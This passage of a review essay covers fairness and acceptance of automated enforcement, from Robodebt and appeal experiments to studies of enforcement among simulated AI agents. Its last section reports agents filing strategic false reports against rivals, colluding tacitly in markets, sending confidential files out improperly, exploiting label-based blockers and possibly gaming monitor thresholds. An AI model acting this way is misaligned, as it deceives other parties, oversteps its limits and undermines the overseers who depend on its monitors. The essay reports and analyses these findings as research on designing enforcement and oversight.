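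The government expected a package of welfare measures, mainly Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost at more than A$2.4 billion, about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements.

### What the record shows about trust

The court records contain strong evidence of distress but do not measure trust. Before the 2021 settlement, 680 people filed objections, and many described shame and hurt at being wrongly branded welfare cheats. Some wrote of financial hardship or thoughts of suicide. A mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she says he did not owe.

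These people were about 0.1 per cent of the class, and they chose to write, so their letters cannot show how common such feelings were. The small number of objections also does not show that the others were content, because the court asked about a settlement, not the scheme, and people who had lost faith in the government might have seen little point in replying. Measuring how much trust the scheme destroyed would require a survey that followed recipients before and after their debts, alongside similar people without debts.

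### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

An appeal can correct a single case or the rule behind it. If a driver proves that they entered the bus lane to let an ambulance through, the council should cancel that fine, but it has no reason to doubt the others. If another driver proves that the sign had fallen down, every fine issued on that stretch of road while it was down is in doubt. Cancelling only the second driver's fine would leave everyone else to make the same argument separately.

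Robodebt applicants showed that the rule itself was faulty, but the department treated each case as an individual exception. In late 2016 it was sending out 20,000 notices a week. At that rate, it sent more notices in a day than the tribunal made decisions against it in six years.

Correcting a rule means both ending its use and repaying the people it wrongly charged. The November 2019 announcement protected people from new debts based on averaging alone, but those who had already paid had to wait for refunds, which began in July 2020. Likewise, an enforcer that quietly fixes its software after losing an appeal still hasn't repaid the people it wrongly penalised before the fix.

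According to the 2021 judgment, the government should have either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them. One tribunal member can be wrong, and an agency that rewrote its rules after every defeat might make them worse. These risks are reasons to get an authoritative ruling quickly.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal under a 2024 law, which Kyrou described while it was still a bill. The new tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and can send important cases to a panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy president. Other members must usually consider the panel's decisions when they decide similar cases. A revived Administrative Review Council watches for problems across government.

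Kyrou believes that these powers would have led the tribunal to confront averaging by March 2017, but acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. An applicant whose debt is about to be cancelled has little reason to refuse for other people's benefit. The duty to report systemic problems is therefore an important safeguard, because it applies even if no applicant is willing to continue.

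## Repeated decisions: how judgments of fairness change with experience

Many people affected by Robodebt dealt with the department for months, and a driver may pass the same speed camera every morning. Yet most experiments on fairness measure one reaction to one decision. The Queensland speeding trial followed drivers for a year but recorded only their offences, so it could not show whether another fine changed their view of the cameras. The few studies that expose people to a series of decisions mostly concern loans and work, but they still help to show whether a first impression lasts and whether people who stay with a system think it fair.

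### Staying with a biased lender

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022) reports a game in which people could apply for a loan from the same bank up to ten times. Each of the 809 American participants played a small business owner who was randomly assigned a credit score and a group, red or blue. They started with 600 coins, which counted towards their real pay. An application cost 50 coins, and an approved loan brought in 100. After each application, participants learned their own result and saw how the bank's AI system had treated at least 1,000 simulated applicants from the two groups. They had to apply once but could then leave at any time.

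Some participants faced a system that treated both groups alike, and others faced one that favoured the red group. The table shows the chance of approval, with the average gain or loss per application in brackets.

| System and group | High credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, either group | 70% (+20 coins) | 30% (−20 coins) |
| Biased, red group | 90% (+40 coins) | 40% (−10 coins) |
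| Biased, blue group | 50% (0 coins) | 20% (−30 coins) |

If a high score means someone deserves a loan, both systems made the right decision 70 per cent of the time. They differed only in how they treated the two groups.

At the end, participants rated the system's fairness on six questions, for a total between 6 and 30. The average rating and number of applications were almost the same for both systems. But the blue group rated the biased system 0.7 points lower than participants rated the unbiased one, and applied 0.7 fewer times. The red group's ratings and applications were each about 0.6 higher, though these differences could be due to chance.

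Participants with better credit scores kept applying to the bank for longer, presumably because applying was profitable, but they did not rate the bank as any fairer. Each step up the 12-step credit scale was associated with 0.19 more applications, or about two more between the bottom and the top.

Credit scores did affect how people judged bias. Participants with high scores thought the biased system was less fair than the unbiased one, while those with the lowest scores thought it was slightly fairer, if anything. Most of that approval came from low scorers in the red group, whom the system favoured even though they had the weakest claim to a loan. Drivers whom a faulty camera often misses might likewise have no complaint about it.

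Participants in an earlier experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues, who each received a single decision, did rate an unbiased system as fairer. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that people who deal with a system repeatedly start to focus on what they can gain from it. They also acknowledge that "red" and "blue" mean much less to people than race or sex. Because the two experiments differ in both the number of decisions and the kind of groups used, the contrast does not establish that repetition made people care less about bias.

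### One's own chances and other people's

A second experiment separated the effect of people's own prospects from the effect of their position relative to others. All 636 participants belonged to the red group and had the same chances of approval, 70 per cent with a high score and 30 per cent with a low one. Only the treatment of the blue group varied. Participants stayed about equally long whether the bank treated the blue group better than the red group, worse or the same.

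Participants gave the highest fairness ratings to the bank that favoured the other group. Some explained that it approved most people with high scores, or that even people with low scores had a chance. They seem to have credited the bank with being generous, even though other people benefited.

Gemalmaz and Yin then combined the data from both experiments. When the bank's overall approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, fairness ratings were about 1 point higher. When a participant's own chance of approval was 10 percentage points higher, they applied about 0.4 more times. The system's accuracy had no clear link with its fairness rating. This analysis was exploratory, and the effects of accuracy and approval rates are hard to separate because the two varied together in the experiments. Still, the results suggest that a lenient enforcer could seem fairer without being more accurate.

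The game recorded after every round whether people stayed, but people rated fairness only once. The ratings therefore show how people judged a system after several decisions, not how their judgment changed from one decision to the next. People who left early had also seen less of the system when they rated it.

### A chance to improve

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024), participants could also try to raise their credit score before each application. In the first of three experiments, an attempt cost 5 coins and worked 44 per cent of the time. Success raised the chance of approval by 7 percentage points, which was worth an average of 7 coins per application. An attempt was therefore worth about 3 coins (0.44 × 7) for each application a person still planned to make, so it covered its cost after two applications.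 The biased system gave red applicants a chance of approval 20 percentage points higher than blue applicants with the same score.

Bias made no detectable difference to what the 368 participants did. On average, they tried to improve their scores 4.1 times under either system, and applied 6.2 times to the unbiased bank and 6.6 times to the biased one. Yet the disfavoured group, who kept applying and working on their scores, rated the biased system 1.4 points less fair than participants rated the unbiased one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.8).

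The second experiment, with 713 people, varied who could improve most easily. When improvement was hardest for people with low scores, the disfavoured group rated the system 2.1 points lower than participants rated the unbiased one. When improvement was easiest for them, the gap was 0.6 points and could be due to chance. Gemalmaz and Yin suspect that people with a realistic hope of improving compare themselves with their own past rather than with the other group. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap, and the researchers did not test whether the gaps differed.

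In the third experiment, the bank favoured men over women, and the 416 participants applied as their own sex. Women who faced this bias rated the system 1.4 points lower, but they did not detectably apply less or try less often to improve. Men rated the bank that favoured them 18.9 on average, the same as the average for the unbiased bank. People can therefore stay with a system that is biased against a group they really belong to, at least in a short game with modest sums at stake.

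The disfavoured participants in these experiments did not leave sooner, unlike the blue group in 2022. The hope of a better score may have kept them playing, though other details of the game had also changed. Gemalmaz and Yin warn that if different groups use a system equally, that is not evidence that the system is fair. They suggest that advice on how to improve could keep users while a company fixes a biased system, but could not replace the fix.

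Continued use is even weaker evidence that people think a system is fair when the system enforces rules, because most people cannot leave. A driver who needs the road to get to work will keep using it whatever they think of the camera. Obeying the rule gives drivers control over future fines, but only if the camera is accurate. A driver who gets fined despite obeying is more like the low scorers who found improvement hardest, and may be more sensitive to how the city treats everyone else.

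### Voice that changes nothing

The participants in the lending games could leave or improve, but they could not object. *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977), by the psychologist Robert Folger, varied whether people had a voice and whether their unfair pay improved over successive rounds. Repeated rounds let people check whether speaking up works. People who object and then see their pay rise can conclude that the objection helped, while those who object in every round and see no change have good reason to think that nobody is listening. When voice never improves an unfair outcome, people are less satisfied than if they had no voice, which psychologists call the frustration effect.

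Raised hopes may be part of the reason. Hildreth, Moore and Blader found that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want, so a refusal may disappoint them more. Menke's *Voice Content* (1990) cites a similar warning from Tyler and two colleagues in 1985 that voice without any control over the decision could increase feelings of injustice. In Menke's experiment, 104 students reacted to a simulated appraisal of an employee's work. They considered the procedure fairer when comments could influence the result and when the person in charge treated people considerately.

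This seems to conflict with the 1990 experiment, in which students who spoke only after the decision still rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say did. But those students spoke only once, and they knew it was too late to change the decision. An appeal, by contrast, implies that the decision might change, and a person who files several appeals without success can compare that expectation with the results.

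People may react especially badly if they think an invitation to speak was insincere. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, surveyed 137 employees and 14 managers of a Dutch healthcare organisation about "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they do not intend to consider. Employees who perceived more pseudo voice spoke up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict within their groups. Since this was a survey, the conflict may have come first and made people suspicious of their managers. The harm also seems to depend on people noticing the insincerity. Until they do, the invitation can make a procedure seem fair, so an experiment with a single decision might record this benefit and miss the later resentment.

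People facing enforcement may doubt from the start that anyone will listen. In *Procedural justice in authority relations*, Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007) found in two experiments that voice had less influence on judgments of a procedure when people's outcomes depended heavily on the authority. They argue that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. A benefit recipient facing a large debt depends on the authority in this way, but also has a bad outcome, which is when procedure matters most in the pattern Brockner and Wiesenfeld described. The two effects are therefore opposed, and which is larger probably depends on whether people have seen an objection succeed.

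If appeals can backfire in this way, a falling number of appeals is ambiguous. Drivers may be appealing less because the fines became more accurate, or because earlier refusals convinced them that appealing was pointless. A council could tell which by checking a random sample of uncontested fines for errors.

### When an error happens, and how bad it is

People who see the same number of errors may still judge a system differently, depending on when the errors happen. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw 14 images that an AI system had apparently classified. The system made either no mistakes or one false alarm, in which it called something harmless dangerous. The false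 alarm was minor or severe, and came first, last or at a random point.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. It averaged 3.35 when a minor mistake came last, so a late mistake did not always reduce trust much. Across both levels of severity, trust averaged 3.01 when the mistake came at the end and 3.11 when it came at the beginning.

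The evidence that a severe error is worse when it comes late is fairly weak. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Freel and colleagues left out the participants who had seen no mistake (p = 0.08). Comparisons between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. Participants also gave their rating straight after the last image, when a late mistake was still fresh. Some who had seen an early mistake wrote that the correct answers that followed had won them over, which suggests that the effect of a late mistake might also fade if the system then did well.

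The timing of a survey could therefore change its result. A council that surveys drivers just after a camera has sent out a batch of wrongful fines may find less trust than it would have a month earlier or later. Freel and colleagues also warn that designers could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends well, which would raise trust in the system without improving it.

### Trust after an apology

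Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, measured trust repeatedly, before and after a run of biased recommendations. Their 121 participants, mostly psychology students in Germany, played hiring managers over 12 rounds. In each round, a human colleague or an automated system suggested a shortlist, which participants could accept or reject. The shortlists in rounds 5 to 8 contained mostly men, although the company wanted a diverse workforce. Before round 9, participants received an apology and were told the problem had been solved, and the later shortlists were balanced again.

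Participants at first trusted the human more than the automated system, which they thought less able but also less biased. The biased shortlists then damaged trust in the human more than trust in the system. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people are supposed to expect near-perfection from machines. Trust in the human also recovered more after the apology.

The system had lost less trust, so it had less to regain, and its weaker recovery does not necessarily mean that people are less willing to forgive a machine. Participants may also have thought that a person can learn from a mistake but a program does not change. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the apology because every participant received it together with better shortlists. Separating the two effects would require giving some participants only the apology and others only the better shortlists.

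What participants did hardly depended on who advised them.

| Share of shortlists accepted | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 (biased) | Rounds 9–12 (after the apology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Automated system | 69% | 28% | 69% |

These shares returned exactly to their starting levels once the shortlists improved, so the bias had no visible lasting effect on behaviour. An enforcer that looked only at behaviour would have missed the difference in trust between the human and the machine.

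Some participants had read a warning at the start that their adviser could make errors. For the automated system, this warning made trust fall further and then recover more. After the apology, participants accepted 74 per cent of the system's shortlists if they had read the warning and 62 per cent if they had not. However, the researchers had excluded 74 people who misremembered which adviser they had or whether they had read a warning. When the researchers included these people and three others, most of the evidence for the warning's effect on trust disappeared.

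Both studies concern trust in an adviser, which differs from accepting an authority. The hiring managers could reject a shortlist without penalty, and nobody was judging them. People who have paid a wrongful fine might respond differently to an apology, and will probably want their money back first.

### Bad encounters with the police

*Asymmetry in the Impact of Encounters with Police* (2006), by the political scientist Wesley Skogan, used a survey of Chicago residents to compare confidence in the police among people who had had good, bad or no recent contact with them. A bad experience affected confidence 4 to 14 times as much as a good one. The effect of polite and fair treatment was so small that it could have been zero. Skogan found a similar pattern in surveys from seven other urban areas in three countries.

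If this is right, polite officers can prevent a loss of confidence but can hardly increase it. In *Contact and Confidence* (2009), a reply based on London surveys, Ben Bradford, Jonathan Jackson and Elizabeth Stanko also found that bad encounters lowered people's opinions of the police more than good ones raised them. But people who were pleased with an encounter did think somewhat better of the police's fairness and community engagement. Whether good encounters help may therefore depend on which opinion researchers ask about.

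A more basic objection is that a survey taken at one time cannot show whether a bad encounter lowered someone's opinion of the police or a low opinion made the encounter seem bad. Gibson's objection to Tyler was much the same. Thiago Oliveira and colleagues addressed it in *Are Trustworthiness and Legitimacy 'Hard to Win, Easy to Lose'?* (2021) by surveying the same Australians twice and examining how their views changed after contact with the police. Good and bad encounters had effects of similar size on trust in the police's fairness, but bad ones had a larger effect on trust in their effectiveness. The Queensland breath-testing trial also found small gains from better treatment, and earlier opinions cannot explain them because the treatment was assigned at random.

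Bad encounters thus probably affect some judgments more than good ones do, but good ones seem to have some effect too. Speed cameras may have a worse problem than the police, because they offer few good encounters. An officer who stops a driver and finds nothing wrong can say thank you, but a camera gives no sign when it correctly ignores a law-abiding driver, so drivers hear from the system only when they are fined.

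### An invented model of acceptance over time

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what follows if bad experiences count for more than good ones. A person's acceptance of an enforcement system, *L*, runs from 0 to 1. A good experience closes 5 per cent of the gap between *L* and 1, and a bad one removes 20 per cent of *L*. For someone at 0.5, a good experience raises acceptance to 0.525 and a bad one lowers it to 0.4.

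If a share *p* of experiences are bad, and good and bad ones arrive in random order, the average change in *L* from one experience is:

0.05(1 − *p*)(1 − *L*) − 0.2*pL*

The first part is the average gain from good experiences and the second is the average loss from bad ones. Acceptance settles, on average, where the two are equal:

0.05(1 − *p*)(1 − *L*) = 0.2*pL*

Moving all the terms with *L* to one side gives 0.05(1 − *p*) = *L*[0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*], and so:

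*L* = 0.05(1 − *p*) / (0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p*)

When 10 per cent of experiences are bad, the average is 0.045/0.065, or 0.69. When 5 per cent are bad, it is 0.0475/0.0575, or 0.83. Individuals keep moving above and below these averages. Someone at 0.69 who has a bad experience drops to 0.55 and needs eight good ones in a row to get back.

The influence of people's initial acceptance fades slowly with experience. When 10 per cent of experiences are bad, it takes about ten experiences to halve the distance between the average person's acceptance and 0.69. A study that stops after one or two decisions would therefore mostly measure the goodwill or suspicion people started with.

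The model may also explain why studies disagree about asymmetry. Starting from 0.69, a bad experience lowers acceptance about nine times as much as a good one raises it, because there is a lot to lose and little left to gain. Starting from 0.2, the loss and the gain are both 0.04. Researchers could therefore find a large asymmetry among people who trust an authority and none among people who do not, even if everyone follows the same rule.

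Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 0.05 shows that acceptance settles at *G*/(*G* + 4*B*) for *G* good experiences and *B* bad ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 experiences are bad and that everyone who has a bad one appeals.

| Effect of the appeals | Good | Bad | Acceptance settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals available | 90 | 10 | 0.69 |
| Five bad experiences become good, and the other five people feel no worse | 95 | 5 | 0.83 |
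| Five become good, and the other five people have a second bad experience | 95 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Two become good, and the other eight people have a second bad experience | 92 | 16 | 0.59 |
| Nobody wins, but all ten feel well treated, which adds a good experience | 100 | 10 | 0.71 |

An appeal process that corrects half the bad experiences is very valuable if losing does no further harm, but almost all of that benefit disappears if every failed appeal counts as a second bad experience. In that case, appeals lower acceptance unless at least 47 per cent of them succeed. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of the decisions that users contested under the DSA, so how they treat users whose complaints fail could matter a great deal. A slow form followed by a standard refusal might well count as a second bad experience, while a prompt answer that addresses the user's argument might not.

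In the last row, acceptance rises slightly even though the appeals correct nothing. This can happen with pseudo voice until people notice. The model also counts a deserved fine as a bad experience if the driver resents it, so cancelling deserved fines would raise acceptance as much as cancelling wrongful ones.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a good experience. If every uneventful trip past a camera counts, a driver has hundreds of good experiences a year, and an occasional fine has little effect on acceptance. If drivers notice the system only when it fines them, they have no good experiences, and three fines cut acceptance roughly in half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

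## Enforcement among AI agents: reports, penalties and review

In the cases so far, software enforced rules against people, but software can also break rules. An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, usually with the help of a language model. Companies use agents to write adverts, and some people let agents post messages for them. When agents with different owners compete on one platform, people cannot watch everything they do, so researchers have begun to test reporting systems, fines and courts on simulated agents. These experiments mostly measure how well the enforcement works and barely examine explanation or appeal.

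### Who enforces, and with what penalties

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes enforcement by a central authority, by other agents, and by the agent itself. Each can either make a breach impossible or penalise it afterwards. Similarly, a city can close a bus lane to cars with a barrier, or use a camera to penalise drivers who enter it.

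The operator (the person or company that runs an agent) can also intervene. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get explicit approval from the person they act for before making irreversible or expensive deals. It also recommends naming arbitrators and allowing time to cancel large commitments, but warns that these work only at human speed. By the time an arbitrator cancels a sale, an agent may have resold the goods several times.

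Penalties for agents resemble those for people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes cuts to an agent's reward, limits on what it may do and temporary exclusion, all of which can become more severe with repeated breaches. A platform can also start with a warning or remove an agent permanently.

The idea of starting with small penalties long predates AI agents. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems without exhausting them. Her principles for lasting institutions include graduated sanctions, which are light for a first offence and heavier for later ones, and quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes. They also include letting the people affected by the rules help to change them. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*,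 argue that designers of online platforms have neglected this kind of participation. They add that suggestion boxes and non-binding polls can make a platform seem more legitimate without giving its members any power, much like the "pseudo voice" that employers sometimes offer.

In 2012, Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis wrote several of Ostrom's principles as logical rules that a program could apply to agents sharing a scarce resource. Exceptions to such rules have to be written in advance. In an example by Yan and colleagues, a program fines an agent, Alice, for missing a deadline unless it has a record that Alice is in an emergency. If nobody recorded the emergency, only a later review could correct the fine, as with the driver who pulled into the bus lane for an ambulance.

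Cheap dispute resolution also invites abuse. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which an agent pays 1 unit to file a complaint. If the complaint succeeds, the offender pays 5 units and the victim receives 3. If it is false or invalid, the filer pays another 2. Unless the market refunds the fee, the filer gains 2 units overall by winning and loses 3 by losing, so complaining pays only when the chance of success is above 60 per cent. This discourages false complaints, but also genuine ones from victims with weak evidence.

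### Agents that report their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when competing agents can get one another removed, using three simulations of up to 15 rounds each. In one, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on a social media platform and competed for simulated users' votes. In another, 16 to 64 chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer that simulated users preferred. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fished in a lake whose stock would collapse if they took too much.

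Every agent read the rules, which banned things such as deceptive adverts, and could report other agents for breaking them. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more. Half the agents were "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had instructions to win at all costs, which in some cases also included a hint or an explicit order to misuse reports.

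The simplest system removed every agent that anyone reported. The specially trained bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones, but they also filed false reports against rivals, which nobody had trained them to do. As a result, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot simulations.

In the fishing simulation, the same kind of bad agent mostly reported real offenders. Removing any rival helps an advertiser, whereas removing a greedy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else. Ye and Steinhardt infer that the false reports were strategic. The agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

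### What checking the reports achieved

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simplest system with four others.

| System | What happens after a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the accused agent |
| Checked | A small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear breach |
| Backfire | The same check takes place, but the system removes the reporter if the report is invalid |
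| RepVote | The system weighs each report by the reporter's record, and checks the accused agent once the weights add up to a threshold |
| EscRepVote | The same, but each further false report harms the reporter's record more |

They scored each system by comparing the share of rule-breaking agents it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A system that removed agents at random would score 1. A score of 2 means, roughly, that the system removed twice as large a share of the rule-breakers as of the compliant agents. The table shows the scores for the specially trained bad agents and for those with open instructions to misuse reports.

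| System | Trained: adverts | Trained: chatbots | Trained: fishing | Instructed: adverts | Instructed: chatbots | Instructed: fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

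Checking reports worked better than automatic removal in almost every case. Removing agents for invalid reports worked best against agents that constantly abused the system, but it did worse than chance among the trained chatbots. An honest mistake brought the same penalty as a deliberate lie, and the small model that checked the reports also made mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested, and it usually needed less checking than the system that examined every report.

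Both reputation systems give each reporter a starting reputation of 2/3. Under RepVote, a reporter with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*). One report is enough to trigger a check if the reporter's reputation is at least 2/3. An agent that files one false report for every two valid ones can therefore keep triggering checks on its own indefinitely.

EscRepVote closes this loophole by counting the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. An agent now needs 6 valid reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three.

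The same arithmetic would eventually weaken honest reporters. If one in ten of an honest agent's reports is mistaken, its reputation after 20 reports, two of them false, is 20/30, just enough to trigger a check. After 40 reports, four of them false, its reputation is 38/69, or 0.55, and it needs support from other agents to trigger one. Fifteen rounds may be too few for this to matter, but a platform that ran for months would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

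Half the agents in each simulation were rule-breakers, but real platforms may have far fewer. Suppose a system removes 60 per cent of rule-breakers and 20 per cent of compliant agents, for a score of about 3. With 500 of each, it removes 300 rule-breakers and 100 compliant agents. With 50 rule-breakers and 950 compliant agents, its score is the same, but it removes 30 rule-breakers and 190 compliant agents, so most of the removals are wrongful.

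The scores may also count some wrongful removals as correct. Ye and Steinhardt classed an agent as a rule-breaker if a stronger language model found any breach during the run, so removing an agent over a rival's false accusation still counted as correct if the agent had done something else wrong. The scores measure which agents the systems removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

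The experiment varied only how the systems handled reports. All agents received the rules and saw a list of removed agents, but removed agents got no explanation and could not appeal or return. The checking model received no input from the accused agent either. Its role was like that of the officer who reviews bus-lane photographs before the fines go out.

### Fines for collusion

Removal is a blunt penalty for companies that the market needs. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller penalties in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model. Both firms could make the same two products and repeatedly decided how much of each to supply. The price of a product fell as the firms supplied more of it. They could keep prices up if each left one product to the other, and earlier research had found that language models learn to do this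 without exchanging messages.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes.

| Regime | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| A written ban on collusion | 3.02 | 44% |
| Monitoring, notices and penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and with one model collusion was worse under it. Monitoring with penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. A program looked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, then issued a warning, a fine of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, or a suspension. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Holding back suspensions in this way is close to Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

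These penalties do not require the firms to accept them as legitimate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a purely selfish firm will stop colluding if *pS* is at least as large as the extra profit from collusion, where *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is its cost. If collusion brings in an extra $300 a round and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to cost the firm at least $600.

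The monitor and the collusion score relied on much the same measures, so a firm that learned to stay just under the monitor's thresholds would look less collusive, whether or not its customers benefited. The researchers acknowledge that firms might game the thresholds. The number of fines also doesn't show how many were deserved.

Firms in the third regime received a notice every round with their status, the conduct under scrutiny, the penalties and advice on how to recover. Firms under the written ban received no such notices, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of explanation from that of the fines. Penalties could expire, and a firm could earn credits against fines after two rounds of improvement. This gave firms some control over later penalties, but they could not appeal, so they had no way to undo a wrongful fine.

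### Telling agents more about a rule

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) comes closer to testing explanation. In the main experiment, an agent had to get a confidential file processed, and an outside specialist offered a better reward than the permitted internal one. With no rule, the agent sent the file out improperly in 12 per cent of 384 episodes, and a brief rule reduced this to 7 per cent. A detailed rule explained that summarising or relabelling the file did not lift the restriction and that the agent could ask for approval. It reduced the rate to zero without any penalty.

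This can be reconciled with the failure of the written ban on collusion. Sending a file is a single act that an agent can recognise as forbidden, whereas dividing a market happens gradually. The agent with the file could also get approval and still earn 9 points instead of 10, while the firms gave up much more by obeying the ban on collusion.

More information can also backfire. In another experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the system capped each request at 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were supposed to maximise everyone's welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 when the cap was hidden to 16 in 256 when agents could see it. Some agents had treated the cap as a target, as drivers might if they learned a speed camera's margin of tolerance. Requests for exactly 30 fell to zero when the instructions also asked agents to request only what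 they needed.

These experiments varied what agents knew before they acted, so they tested the effect of explaining a rule, not of explaining a decision. Some versions of the file experiment included a program that blocked forbidden actions and then let the agent try something else. What agents did after being blocked depended a good deal on whether the program left a loophole. When the program tracked the file's original restriction, agents then finished the task properly in 44 of 51 blocked episodes. When it relied on the file's current label, agents later broke the rule in 8 of 32 blocked episodes, because changing the file could also change the label.

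### Simulated courts

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave simulated agents access to a court. A language model played a company trying to maximise profit, and others played three workers with different personalities. The company could cut pay or spend less on safety, and the workers could negotiate, strike or sue. The researchers ran each version six times, with each run covering four simulated months.

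In one version, the court started without any laws, and another language model wrote them as cases came in. The workers' welfare, a combined measure of money, hours, wages and safety, averaged 68, compared with 59 when there was no legal system. The company kept looking for new ways to exploit the workers as the law closed old ones. In a corrupt version, rulings and new laws that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The workers then sued about half as often, and the company's own lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3 per run.

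In a further comparison, workers' average welfare was 70 when they had to pay a fee and miss work to sue, and 75 when suing was free. This agrees with Ostrom's advice to keep dispute resolution cheap, but the evidence is weak. If the published standard deviations describe differences between runs, the gap is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

The researchers varied corruption and the cost of going to court, but not explanation, outcome control or a right to have a penalty reviewed. A worker who sues an employer is asking for enforcement rather than appealing against it.

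The simulated workers also do not show how real workers would feel about a corrupt court. In another part of the study, language models simulated 10,000 people from each of four countries deciding whether to commit crimes. For a country with an official assault rate of 0.01 per cent, one model produced a rate of 36 per cent and another matched the official figure. If the choice of model can make that much difference, the actions and writing of simulated workers are poor evidence about human perceptions.

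### Review steps on paper

The most complete set of review steps, in *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), is still mainly a proposal. It is designed for a knowledge base that many agents write together. The system accepts a new entry if no agent objects within a few hours. An objection leads to an optional discussion and a vote. If the vote is unclear, an arbiter considers whether the process was fair, not whether the entry is true. If someone contests the arbiter's decision, a person takes over.

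Trusted agents can also dispute an entry after the system has accepted it. A panel with none of the original reviewers then reviews the entry again. Agents gain reputation if they win a dispute and lose some if they don't. They can file only a limited number of disputes in a given period, because a program could otherwise contest the same entry endlessly with almost no effort.

Agents that misbehave face warnings, then limits on their activity, suspension and finally a ban. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory from one task to the next, so a warning may not change what they do later. The system therefore has to enforce its limits itself. It also lets agents and their operators look up the rules and the agent's status. Agents that seem to be malfunctioning are quarantined, which gives operators time to repair them before the usual penalties apply.

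Johnson tested part of the design on 100 simulated agents of seven types, some of them unreliable. Under moderate pressure from bad agents, 83 per cent of the entries the system accepted were good, compared with 79 per cent under a simple majority vote. Under heavier pressure, the figures were 81 and 74 per cent. Much of the benefit came from hiding votes until everyone had voted.

But the simulation never triggered the penalties or the limits on disputes, and it did not test the discussion stage, so nobody has measured the effects of the design's explanation and review features. Most of the review steps also concern entries. An agent can challenge a false entry, but the design has no similar panel for an agent that thinks its own suspension was a mistake.

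### Whose acceptance matters

Suppose a shopkeeper hires a company to run an advertising agent, and a platform removes the agent after a rival's false report. The agent stops posting, the company has to investigate, and the shopkeeper loses sales. All three are in some sense subject to the enforcement, but a notice in the agent's instructions may never reach the shopkeeper.

The company might also accept a few wrongful removals more readily than the shopkeeper would, because it may have thousands of agents and the shopkeeper has only one. Johnson's design notifies the operator when penalties become more serious, but the operator would still have to tell the customer. None of the studies of simulated agents asked real operators or customers whether they would accept the enforcement.

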